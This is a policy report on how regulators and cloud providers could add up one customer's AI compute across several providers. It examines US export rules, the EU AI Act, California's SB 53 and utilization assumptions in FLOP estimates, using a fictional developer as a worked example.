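# Adding Up a Customer's AI Compute Across Several Cloud Providers

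## Why no single provider sees a customer's total compute

Compute is the computing work, or the capacity for it, that goes into training and running AI systems. Many developers rent at least part of theirs. A data center for advanced AI holds tens of thousands of specialized chips, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites the large upfront cost and economies of scale as reasons developers so often use someone else's. The firms that rent out the chips are called compute providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do this as part of a general cloud business, while other providers specialize in AI. A customer may reserve a block of chips for several years or pay more for capacity at short notice. Either way, the customer uses the machines over a network while the provider keeps them powered, cooled and connected.

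Some AI rules make a provider's duties toward a customer depend on how much compute the customer uses. Heim and colleagues argue for this approach because the systems that could pose the most serious risks need very large amounts of compute to train and deploy, and few customers buy that much. A check that begins only at a high level of use therefore covers the developers of concern and exempts nearly everyone else. A due diligence tier is a level of customer checking that applies once a customer's compute passes a set amount, called the threshold. At the bottom tier, a provider might only have to confirm the customer's identity. At higher tiers, it might have to establish who owns the customer and what the chips are for, or notify a government. Thresholds are usually set in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) when a rule concerns work done, and in FLOP per second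 when it concerns capacity.

A threshold on a customer's total compute is hard for a single provider to apply. If the threshold is 100 units and a developer rents 30 units from each of four providers, its total of 120 puts it in the higher tier. But each provider can measure only the 30 units it supplies, so all four carry out the checks for a small customer and, as far as they can tell, have followed the rule.

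### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider knows a good deal about the work done on its own machines. To bill customers, it counts chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour) by customer and type of chip. It can also measure the electricity the machines draw and the traffic that passes between them and to the outside. These measurements vary with the type of work. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, constantly exchanging data, whereas a finished model that serves users handles a stream of separate requests that rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues judged that billing records and basic technical data would probably let providers recognize a frontier training run and work out how much compute it used. They also judged that a provider could not verify which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular evaluation, without access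 to the customer's code and data.

A cloud provider can't measure the compute a customer uses in a rival's data center or in one the customer runs itself. Capacity abroad also presents a legal obstacle, because a regulator may have no power to demand records from a foreign firm.

Information about a customer's compute can be split among several companies even at a single site. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed with Volta Infra, a London start-up, for capacity in Tydal, Norway. Nvidia provides the chips and the bitcoin-mining company Bitdeer provides the data center, according to 钟 (2026), in *Anthropic签署100亿美元挪威算力大单*. Presumably, Bitdeer has the power readings and Volta has the customer's name. Large clouds also rent capacity from other companies. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the third-party capacity it rents was arriving late, as the newsletter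 writer Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The owner of those chips records Microsoft as the customer, regardless of whose work runs on them.

### The suppliers of one large developer

Anthropic's obligations are unusually well documented because it had to publish them before listing its shares in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the amended filing of November 10 listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Anthropic owes the three big clouds minimum amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean took these amounts from the November 2 version, which listed $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. By November 10, Google's amount had risen to $121.6 billion and Microsoft's to $49.2 billion,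 according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026).

SpaceX, which owns a large stock of Nvidia chips, is a fourth big supplier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also describes a program called Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic leases dedicated capacity from partners who secure and manage the sites. Anthropic also buys from smaller or newer firms. *Reports* (Kobie, 2026) covered a contract with Nscale for 460 megawatts at one campus, and the two companies have since discussed a second contract of similar value, according to *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* (DCD, 2026). Lambda, a US start-up, is the supplier in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (Kitson, 2026). Volta had just launched when it signed, as *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc,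 2026) noted. Akamai's contract, reported in *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* (Kelly, 2026), is for work on general-purpose processors (CPUs) and would add little to a count of AI chips.

Public documents do not settle whether that list is complete. *Adding it Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. It found eighteen business ties, and in only four did each side name the other. Akamai, for example, named Anthropic but was not named in return. The tie with CoreWeave, another specialist provider, appears in CoreWeave's own releases but in neither company's filings. Alphabet, Google's parent, refers to "a private company", and SpaceX's quarterly report lists a "Customer B".

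For late 2026 these accounts yield the following list.

| Supplier | Reported commitment | Term and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.6 billion | To 2033; a further $125–150 billion of capacity starts between 2028 and 2031 | 东方财富网; Sean |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Sean |
| Microsoft | $49.2 billion | November 2026 to 2033 | 东方财富网; Sean |
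| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Forlini |
| Nscale | $45 billion | Six years | Kobie |
| Lambda | $35 billion | Six years; Anthropic may cancel but has no current plan to | Kitson; 东方财富网 |
| Akamai | $11.6 billion | Seven years; CPUs | Cape Fear Advisors; Kelly |
| Volta | $10 billion | Six years; site in Norway | Stanciuc; 钟 |
| CoreWeave | No figure in either side's filings | Unknown | Cape Fear Advisors |
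| Anthropic Direct (dedicated leased sites) | $125.2 billion in rent | Five-year lease | Forlini |

The customer's compute is spread across nine outside firms and a growing set of dedicated sites, and no supplier holds close to all of it. Google's minimum is about 13 percent of the $900.9 billion, and its share would reach roughly 30 percent at most with the later capacity.

Dollars are a rough guide to compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at a price well above that of comparable multi-year capacity. Much of the remaining compute does not exist yet. About $213.8 billion of the commitments either depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or carried termination rights that a party could already use. Each provider's share also changes. Anthropic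 has built software that assigns workloads to different chips across its clouds, Forlini reports, so a provider that sees its customer's use drop by half cannot tell whether the customer has cut back or moved the work elsewhere.

### How common multi-cloud use is

Anthropic is an extreme case. The best measurement for customers in general comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which wanted to know how easily cloud customers can use one supplier as leverage against another. According to *Appendix I* of its cloud services market investigation, the CMA obtained customer names and yearly spending for 2020 to 2023 from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, then looked for customers that appeared in more than one list. Any scheme that adds up providers' records has to do this kind of record matching.

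The CMA accepted exact name matches and near matches, such as "Company A" and "Company A LTD". Software gave each pair of names a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the CMA chose a cut-off of 0.99 after trying several. It ignored a customer's spending with a provider if the total was below $1,000 a year, partly to leave out customers who were only trying a service.

In 2023, 7.5 percent of customers used at least two of the three clouds, up from 6.8 percent in 2020. These multi-cloud customers accounted for 40.8 percent of spending, up from 37.6 percent. Customers who spent more were more likely to use several clouds. About 2 percent of those spending under $10,000 did so, compared with 50 to 60 percent of those spending over $20 million.

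The CMA warned against reading these as precise estimates. Its matching misses customers whose names are entirely different in two lists, which lowers the estimate of multi-cloud use. A looser cut-off would raise the estimate by matching unrelated customers. The data did not include customers of smaller clouds, so the CMA assumed that half of them used several clouds, a share it thought was, if anything, too high. Two subsidiaries of one firm on two separate clouds counted as multi-cloud use even if their systems never communicated. The data also cover every kind of cloud service, from storage to email, rather than measuring AI chip use directly, and they leave out customers' own data centers.

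According to the CMA, multi-cloud customers with budgets over $20 million placed on average 85 percent of their 2023 spending with their main provider. Suppose the largest provider supplies a fraction *s* of a customer's total compute, and the threshold is *T*. That provider's own records pass *T* only when the total exceeds *T*/*s*, so no provider can tell from its own records that a customer between *T* and *T*/*s* is over the threshold. If spending stands in for compute, *s* is 0.85 for a typical large company, and the gap ends at about 1.2 times the threshold. The gap is wider for the kind of developer the rules target. With an *s* of 0.30, the upper estimate for Google's part of Anthropic's commitments, it extends to 3.3 times the threshold.

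### Ordinary reasons and structuring

Anthropic uses so many suppliers partly because demand for its products took it by surprise in 2026 and it scrambled for capacity wherever it could find some, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Price is another reason, since the software that moves work between clouds helps keep costs down, and Anthropic expects its dedicated sites to be cheaper in the long run than the short-term capacity it now buys. Suppliers may also fail to deliver. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, likens the company's buying to a hedging strategy, and the hedge has already had some use. The industry analyst Nick Patience wrote in November 2026 that Lambda had missed a lease deadline and that up to $44.6 billion of business with Nscale depended on financing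 that nobody had yet found. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, and could put their own needs first when chips run short.

Structuring means splitting activity into parts so that no part reaches a threshold. The term comes from anti-money-laundering law. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a person who breaks a larger sum into small deposits to avoid the report commits an offense even if the money was legally obtained. Structuring differs from ordinary multi-cloud use in its purpose, which does not appear in a provider's usage records. A developer with 30 units at each of four providers looks the same whether it could not find 120 units in one place or wanted to hide its total. Using a second provider can't be sufficient grounds for suspicion, because that rule would flag at least half of the biggest spenders in the CMA's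 data.

Heim and colleagues gave an early warning in 2024 that customers might spread their work over several providers to stay under a compute threshold. They added that splitting becomes harder as frontier training uses more compute. This is true if the threshold stays fixed, because a larger total must then be divided among more providers to keep each one below it. A total of three times the threshold needs at least four providers, and a total of thirty times needs at least thirty-one. A single training run across many sites also needs very fast links between them.

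By late 2026 the point holds only in part. It is still sound for a single training run far above a fixed threshold. It is weaker where a rule counts all of a customer's use over a period, because separate jobs need no link between sites. It is weaker still for a developer whose total is only just over the threshold, and more developers will be in that position if they learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Volta was seven months old when it signed a $10 billion contract, so the number of firms able to provide a substantial share is no longer as small as the list of well-known clouds suggests.

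Someone therefore has to establish the total, in one of three ways. The customer, the only party that should already know its total use, can declare it in an attestation, a signed statement that carries penalties if false. In central aggregation, each provider reports its share to a single body, usually a regulator, which adds up the shares. Providers can also exchange information among themselves and calculate the total without a regulator.

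## What current rules require to be added up

None of the main rules now in force in the United States, the EU or California counts everything a customer rents from all its compute providers. The EU and California come closest, because they require a developer to add up the compute that went into one AI model, wherever the work ran. The newest US rule counts capacity at a data center and can miss a customer that spreads its chips across several data centers.

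### The US rule on remote access

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years it did not restrict renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. It repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a cluster of US chips could therefore try to rent one in another country.

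BIS narrowed this opening on November 19, 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule adds section 744.24 to Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A party now needs a license to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them later, if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that supplies significant compute to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, is exempt.

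A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, which have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each.

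That is a small cluster for frontier AI. A cluster of 760 H100s running all year at 40 percent of peak speed performs about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A customer just under the US threshold at one site would need about a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP of training, the amount at which the EU's strictest duties for AI models begin. It would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶.

### Linked and unlinked sites

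BIS counts capacity at a single data center or across "linked data centers". Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of two sites, which gives it about 11.1 million TPP per site and 22.1 million in all. The arrangement needs a license if the sites are linked, because the capacity at both then counts toward the threshold. Otherwise no license is needed, because each site is under the threshold, even though the customer has nearly twice the threshold in total.

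The gap grows with the number of sites. A customer with 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites has about 111 million TPP. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about fourteen months.

Much therefore depends on what makes two sites linked. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites connected, digitally or otherwise, so that they pool their resources, spread work among themselves and copy each other's data, operating "as a unified whole". An ordinary internet connection presumably isn't enough, since nearly every data center has one. Two sites sharing a single training run probably do count as linked, because the run needs fast connections between them. The case is harder when a customer runs separate jobs at each site, such as serving a finished model at one and running small experiments at the other. Those jobs need no link, so the customer can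 stay under the threshold at each site without losing much.

Morrison Foerster's description also does not limit linkage to sites with the same operator. As Anthropic's use of several clouds shows, a customer can use its own software to move work between rival providers. BIS would have to decide whether such software is enough to link two sites. If it is, each operator's duties depend on what its customer does at a competitor's data center, which the operator can't measure. If only the operators' own networks count, a customer can easily avoid the threshold by never renting more than 750 H100s from any one operator.

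BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so the threshold or the counting method could still change. Morrison Foerster identifies both as key issues for industry comment. It also advises firms with several sites to work out whether BIS would count those sites together, and whether to separate the compute that serves covered customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows that what BIS counts together can affect how data centers are designed. An operator might cut the connections between two sites solely so that BIS would count them separately.

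### One customer or all of them

A provider also needs to know whether to add up use at a site for each covered company separately or for all covered companies together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation is unclear on this. The opening summary of its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to compute supplied to "companies", while the background section refers to "an entity". Law firms' accounts differ too, with Morrison Foerster using the plural and Wiley the singular.

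The difference could decide whether a site needs a license. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s at one site, each has 1.6 million TPP, which is far below the threshold. The site exceeds the threshold only if BIS adds up their compute, which totals 15.8 million TPP.

| Arrangement (700 H100s = 11.1 million TPP) | All covered customers added together | Each customer counted separately |
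|---|---|---|
| One customer, 700 chips at one site | 11.1 million: under | 11.1 million: under |
| One customer, 700 chips at each of two unlinked sites | 11.1 million per site: under | 11.1 million per site: under |
| One customer, 700 chips at each of two linked sites | 22.1 million: over | 22.1 million: over |
| Two unrelated customers, 700 chips each at one site | 22.1 million: over | 11.1 million each: under |

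If the rule is read as counting all covered customers together, the operator only has to identify those customers and add up their capacity. If it is read as counting each customer separately, the operator also has to decide which accounts belong to the same company. For example, two subsidiaries of one Chinese parent might open accounts under unrelated names, and an operator that failed to connect them would count them separately.

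The rule's purpose gives some support to counting each customer separately. BIS wants to keep covered companies from getting enough capacity to train or run advanced models, and ten small, unrelated start-ups do not have that capacity. But the license requirement depends on what the data center supplies, which fits counting everything it supplies to covered companies together. Until BIS clarifies the point, an operator can protect itself by adding up the use of all its covered customers, because if the total is under 12 million TPP, each customer's use is too.

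### What an operator has to know

US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. The authorities can infer that awareness if a firm consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. BIS also requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including whether persons in the covered countries own them directly or indirectly.

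These duties concern who the customer is far more than how much compute it uses elsewhere. An operator has to find out, for example, whether a customer in Singapore has a Chinese parent company. It also has to consider who is renting through a reseller, because the rule covers indirect access. If a covered company rents 400 H100s from an operator directly and another 400 at the same site through a reseller, the two contracts total 12.6 million TPP at that site, which exceeds the threshold even though each contract alone is below it.

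By contrast, use at an unlinked site doesn't count toward the threshold, so an operator has no evident reason to ask about it. The difficulty arises when an operator learns that a customer is balancing work between the operator's site and another firm's, because the two sites may then be linked and the operator can't safely ignore that. A cautious operator might ask every covered customer whether it connects the site to capacity elsewhere, but would have to rely largely on the customer's answer.

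A data center that starts supplying covered companies above the threshold after its chips arrive needs a license at that point, even if the original export was lawful. BIS says the obligation then falls on the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer. Sites that were already supplying such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. BIS will consider applications case by case.

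Because TPP measures capacity, the length of a rental does not affect the sum. A customer renting 750 H100s for a year is under the threshold, while one renting 800 for a week appears to be over it, even though the first can do almost fifty times as much work. Counting capacity is practical, however, because an operator can read it from a contract before any work has run.

The same rule creates one set of regular reports, but they cover chip shipments. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Shipments to US-headquartered companies are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Morrison Foerster specifies that whoever exports or transfers the chips files the reports. These could help BIS follow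 where chips go, but they don't show who later rents the chips from a cloud company.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule controls the chip and treats renting it out as one of its uses. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would instead let the Commerce Department control remote access, much as it controls exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, which may have acted on it since.

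Other countries' export laws may have a similar gap. Hamamoto's *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count* raises the question for Japan, where selling compute to overseas customers is a growing business. A customer that splits its use between American and Japanese providers could fall under two sets of rules, and neither would necessarily count the compute bought from the other country's providers.

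The bill would widen the department's powers, but it contains no compute threshold and no method for combining a customer's use at several providers. If it became law, the department would still have to write a regulation, and it would face the same choice between counting by site and counting by customer.

### Laws that count the compute behind one model

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 make the developer responsible for adding up the compute, and the developer already has records from every provider it uses. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that amount, or of learning that it will. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

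The Act counts cumulative compute. According to its preamble, this includes the main training run and other work meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks or behavior) and generating synthetic training data. Compute counts regardless of who owned the chips. If a developer uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at Google, 4 × 10²⁴ at Amazon and 3 × 10²⁴ in its own data center to train one model, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the developer must notify the Commission.

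This sum is calculated separately for each model. A developer that trains two separate models with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each has used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all, but neither model passes the threshold. Compute used to serve users after release doesn't count, however large it becomes. A company that rented a hundred thousand chips only to run other developers' models would have no training compute to declare.

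One company can also modify a model that another company trained. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, the modifying company generally takes on the duties of a model's developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second uses another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the second company's part is only about 22 percent of the original, so the guidelines would not normally treat that company as the developer of a new model.

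California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. As in the EU, the developer counts compute from all providers and its own machines, but totals it separately for each model. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, is above $500 million.

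Both laws rely on the developer to count honestly. The AI Act requires a developer to document the compute it used for training, and the Commission can demand that documentation. Compute providers hold records that could confirm or contradict the figure, but neither law requires them to report what a customer has used. A compute provider also can't use either threshold to determine which due diligence tier a customer belongs in.

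California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer about to use enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The check would have covered only the resources a customer used at that operator, so a customer could have avoided it by splitting its work across providers. SB 53 left these duties out.

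### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models with possible uses in cyberattacks. A provider would have had 15 days to report after the transaction or after learning of it. The proposal also covered foreign resellers of US cloud services, so that a customer couldn't avoid the check by buying through one.

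Each provider would have reported on its own dealings with the customer. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which called for the reports, provisionally defined the models they should cover. A model counted if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and its developer trained it on a cluster with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The machines in that cluster also had to be in a single data center, with fast connections between them.

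About 101,000 H100s reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision. A foreign developer with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would have had about 1.2 × 10²⁰ in total, but only 0.6 × 10²⁰ at each site. Even if it had used both sites to train one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the provisional definition would not have covered the model. The November 2026 rule improves on this because BIS can at least combine linked sites.

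The department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on training runs. The proposal to identify foreign customers also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect.

### The yearly cap in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, included a cap that covered chips from all suppliers combined. The rule was issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. One exception allowed each final recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s.

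The cap applied to a recipient's combined purchases from all exporters, as PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* explains. A company that bought 1,000 H100s from one exporter and 1,000 from another in the same year had 31.6 million TPP and was over the cap, although each shipment alone was well below it. Neither exporter could have learned of the other sale from its own records, so the recipient had to certify before shipment that it qualified.

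The cap would still not have measured a customer's total compute, because it counted chips delivered, and a customer who rents chips never receives any. If five small cloud companies had each taken 1,700 H100s and rented them all to the same developer, that developer would have had the use of 8,500 chips, or about 134 million TPP, and each cloud company would have been within its limit. Because the cap applied per calendar year, a buyer could also have taken 1,700 chips in December and 1,700 more in January, and had 3,400 within a few weeks.

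The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based other parts of the rule on ownership too. It planned to limit how much TPP each country could receive, and gave certain approved companies their own allocations. In its questions and answers on the rule, BIS acknowledged that different parties might own a data center, guard it, own its chips and have access to the compute, but it wanted the owner of the chips to apply for approval. The rule covered rented use only through a certification required for certain shipments. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the recipient had to certify that it would not transfer the chips, or provide cloud access to them, outside a list of approved countries. If the shipment came to more than 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first export.

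BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule rescinded it, so nobody found out whether exporters and recipients could together keep an accurate total.

### Which rules produce a total

The rules that combine use across suppliers rely on the party that deals with all of them, either the developer of a model or the recipient of the chips. A rule that relies on suppliers alone normally counts only what each supplier knows about. The US rule on linked data centers might be an exception, if BIS decides that a customer's software can link the sites of two different operators.

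| Rule and status | Who counts | What is counted, and over what boundary | Cross-provider total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access, section 744.24: in force since November 19, 2026 | Exporter, or the data center's owner or operator | Capacity above 12 million TPP supplied to covered companies, at one site or across linked sites | Only if the sites are linked; gap for unlinked sites |
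| EU AI Act: in force | Developer | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, for one model | Yes, for each model; gap for separate models and for serving users |
| California's SB 53: in force since January 1, 2026 | Developer | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, for one model | Yes, for each model; same gap as the EU |
| Remote Access Security Act: passed by the House in January 2026 | Nobody specified | No amount or boundary set | No |
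| US cloud proposal of January 2024: not final when its basis for training reports was revoked in January 2025 | Each cloud provider | Large training runs by foreign customers; provisionally, on a cluster in one data center | No; gap for training split between sites |
| AI Diffusion Rule's yearly cap: never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 | Exporters, with the recipient's certification | Chips delivered to one recipient, up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year | Yes, for chips received; gap for rented chips |

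## Turning providers' records into figures that can be added

Compute providers keep usage records mainly to send bills and run their machines, so two providers' records can rarely be compared directly. One may list chip-hours by account and another the size of a reserved block, and each may record the customer under a different name. Anyone who wants a total has to convert the records to a common unit and work out which of them belong to the same customer. An error in either step can wrongly place a customer's total above or below a threshold.

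### From chip-hours to FLOP

Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating how much compute a customer used on a particular cluster. The usual formula multiplies four numbers:

total FLOP = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

The peak is the fastest rate the chip can reach in theory, and utilization is the fraction of that rate it achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so training runs for language models typically reach 20 to 60 percent. The European Commission (2025) sets out the formula in an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act. In one of its examples, a language model took 370,000 H100-hours to train. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

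The Commission also lets developers calculate compute from the model itself. For many language models, total FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values the model learns) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it is trained on. Providers normally know neither number, so they have to calculate compute from the hardware.

A fictional developer, Larkfield AI, rents chips from providers A, B and C for the same 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to an H100's, and runs at 40 percent utilization.

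| Provider | Chips | Chip-hours | Provider's share (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 11.5 million | 1.66 × 10²⁵ |
| B | 6,000 | 8.6 million | 1.24 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 4,000 | 5.8 million | 0.83 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 18,000 | 25.9 million | 3.73 × 10²⁵ |

If a rule sets a threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (an invented figure), Larkfield is well over it. But provider A sees only two-thirds of the threshold, B half and C a third.

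Providers could at least watch for customers who are nearing the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for each provider to track a customer's accumulated chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold. With a warning at one half, A would get one about Larkfield on day 46, but B would never get one because its share ends at 49.8 percent of the threshold. A would then have a reason to ask questions, though it still wouldn't know Larkfield's total across providers.

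### Rented capacity and measured use

The quickest way to fill in the formula is to take the chips and hours from the customer's bill and assume a utilization. Heim and colleagues call the result a theoretical estimate. An empirical estimate uses measurements from the hardware. Counters in a chip record how many instructions it has executed, and a provider can also measure how fast data moves in and out of the chip's memory. A provider with no software access to the machines it rents out can still measure their power use and network traffic. Power use is a rough guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done, so the provider would need to calibrate the readings for each type of chip.

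The two methods can give different totals for Larkfield. Suppose its chips sit idle for 20 of the 60 days while engineers fix a software fault. The bills still cover 60 days, so the theoretical estimate remains 3.73 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Measured usage would cover only the 40 active days and total 2.49 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold.

A provider must subtract idle time only once. Larkfield's utilization averages about 27 percent over the whole rental, including the idle days, so a provider should multiply it by all 60 days. Multiplying by the 40 active days instead subtracts the idle time a second time and gives a total of 1.66 × 10²⁵, which is a third too low.

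Standard monitoring software for Nvidia chips defines "utilization" as the share of time in which a chip is running any program, so a chip can show 95 percent utilization while performing 40 percent of its peak FLOP. If provider A put 95 percent into the formula, it would report 3.94 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Larkfield, which is more than the true total from all three providers.

Heim and colleagues judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter billing records, whereas a customer could distort some hardware measurements by changing how its software runs, though this would probably make the software run more slowly. Not every provider collects detailed measurements from inside its machines, but in six interviews in late 2023 and early 2024, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that providers often do so to improve their services.

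A sensible scheme would therefore start with the bills. With utilization set to 100 percent, the formula gives the most computation a customer could have done. A customer with 500 chips for 60 days could have performed at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold, so no measurement is needed. Larkfield's maximum is 9.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, so its actual utilization is worth measuring.

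### What the total includes

Billing records cover everything a customer ran, from training to serving users, so they suit a rule about the customer's total compute. For a rule about training one model, the total is only an upper limit on the compute that training used.

To get closer, providers would have to separate training from other work. Researchers have used data from an MIT supercomputer to train software that recognizes AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centers, where hardware and software vary more. They also thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a mistake means wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. The total is needed when a customer distributes training across providers, but accuracy also falls in that case, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

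Providers' figures will also differ from a developer's own count for legitimate reasons. The European Commission lets developers leave out compute for evaluating a finished model, for experiments whose results they discard, and for calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. A provider's counters include all of these. If Larkfield told the Commission that it had trained a model with 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its providers' records came to 3.73 × 10²⁵, the gap would justify questions but would not prove that Larkfield had lied.

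### How much depends on the assumed utilization

The formula multiplies everything by utilization, so halving utilization halves the total. The table shows the result for Larkfield, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Assumed utilization | A | B | C | Total | Over 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 1.87 | No |
| 25% | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 2.33 | No |
| 30% | 1.24 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 2.80 | Yes |
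| 40% | 1.66 | 1.24 | 0.83 | 3.73 | Yes |
| 60% | 2.49 | 1.87 | 1.24 | 5.60 | Yes |

Larkfield crosses the threshold at about 27 percent utilization. All the values in the table are plausible for a training run, so an official with only the bills could defend putting Larkfield on either side of the threshold. Utilization is often lower when serving users than when training, so assuming a single figure for all companies will tend to overstate the compute of those that mostly serve models.

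The problem is worse if each provider chooses its own utilization figure. If A assumes 35 percent while B and C assume 20 percent, the shares add up to 2.49 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold, even though no provider has acted unreasonably. A scheme can avoid this by having providers report the chip model, the chip-hours and any measured utilization. Whoever adds up the shares can then calculate the FLOP, using one default wherever utilization wasn't measured.

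Heim and colleagues' own paper shows how easily an assumption gets lost. They estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. At 34 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak speed, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, and about 38,000 of them would be enough for 10²⁶. They presumably used a lower peak speed, but a reader cannot tell that from the final number alone, which is another reason to collect the inputs.

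Some error will remain. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 percent and expects developers to document their assumptions. With that margin, Larkfield's estimate of 3.73 × 10²⁵ means a true total between 2.61 and 4.85 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold even at the low end. For any estimate between about 1.92 and 3.57 × 10²⁵, the true total could be above or below the threshold.

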